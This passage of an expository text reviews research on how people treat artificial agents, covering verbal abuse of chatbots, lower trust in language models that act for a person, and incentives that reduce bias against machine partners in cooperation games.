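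People also abuse artificial agents, and human likeness does not reliably prevent it. Ladak and colleagues think that human-like bodies and prosocial behaviour could reduce abuse by making people care more, but they also cite research that associates human likeness with more abuse. Abuse of chat programs is mostly verbal, which makes it hard to interpret. People rarely insult ordinary objects, because an insult normally needs a target that can understand it. Someone who swears at a chatbot may be treating it as a mere thing or reacting as they would to a person who had annoyed them, and researchers cannot tell which by counting insults.

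People may also trust chat programs less than the simple agents in the games. PsyPost's *Knowing an AI is involved ruins human trust in social games* (2026) describes a study of how people respond when a language model, the type of program behind modern chatbots, acts on another person's behalf. If trust falls in such cases, people may cooperate less with language models out of caution as well as greed. The players in Karpus and colleagues' experiments trusted the AI about as much as they trusted a human, so caution could not explain how they treated it.

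Makovi, Bonnefon and colleagues (2025), in *Rewards and punishments help humans overcome biases against cooperation partners*, conclude that rewards and punishments help people overcome their bias against partners they assume to be machines. These incentives can make people more cooperative without making them care about the machine. Someone who treats a machine fairly only to avoid a penalty may go back to exploiting it once the penalty is gone.
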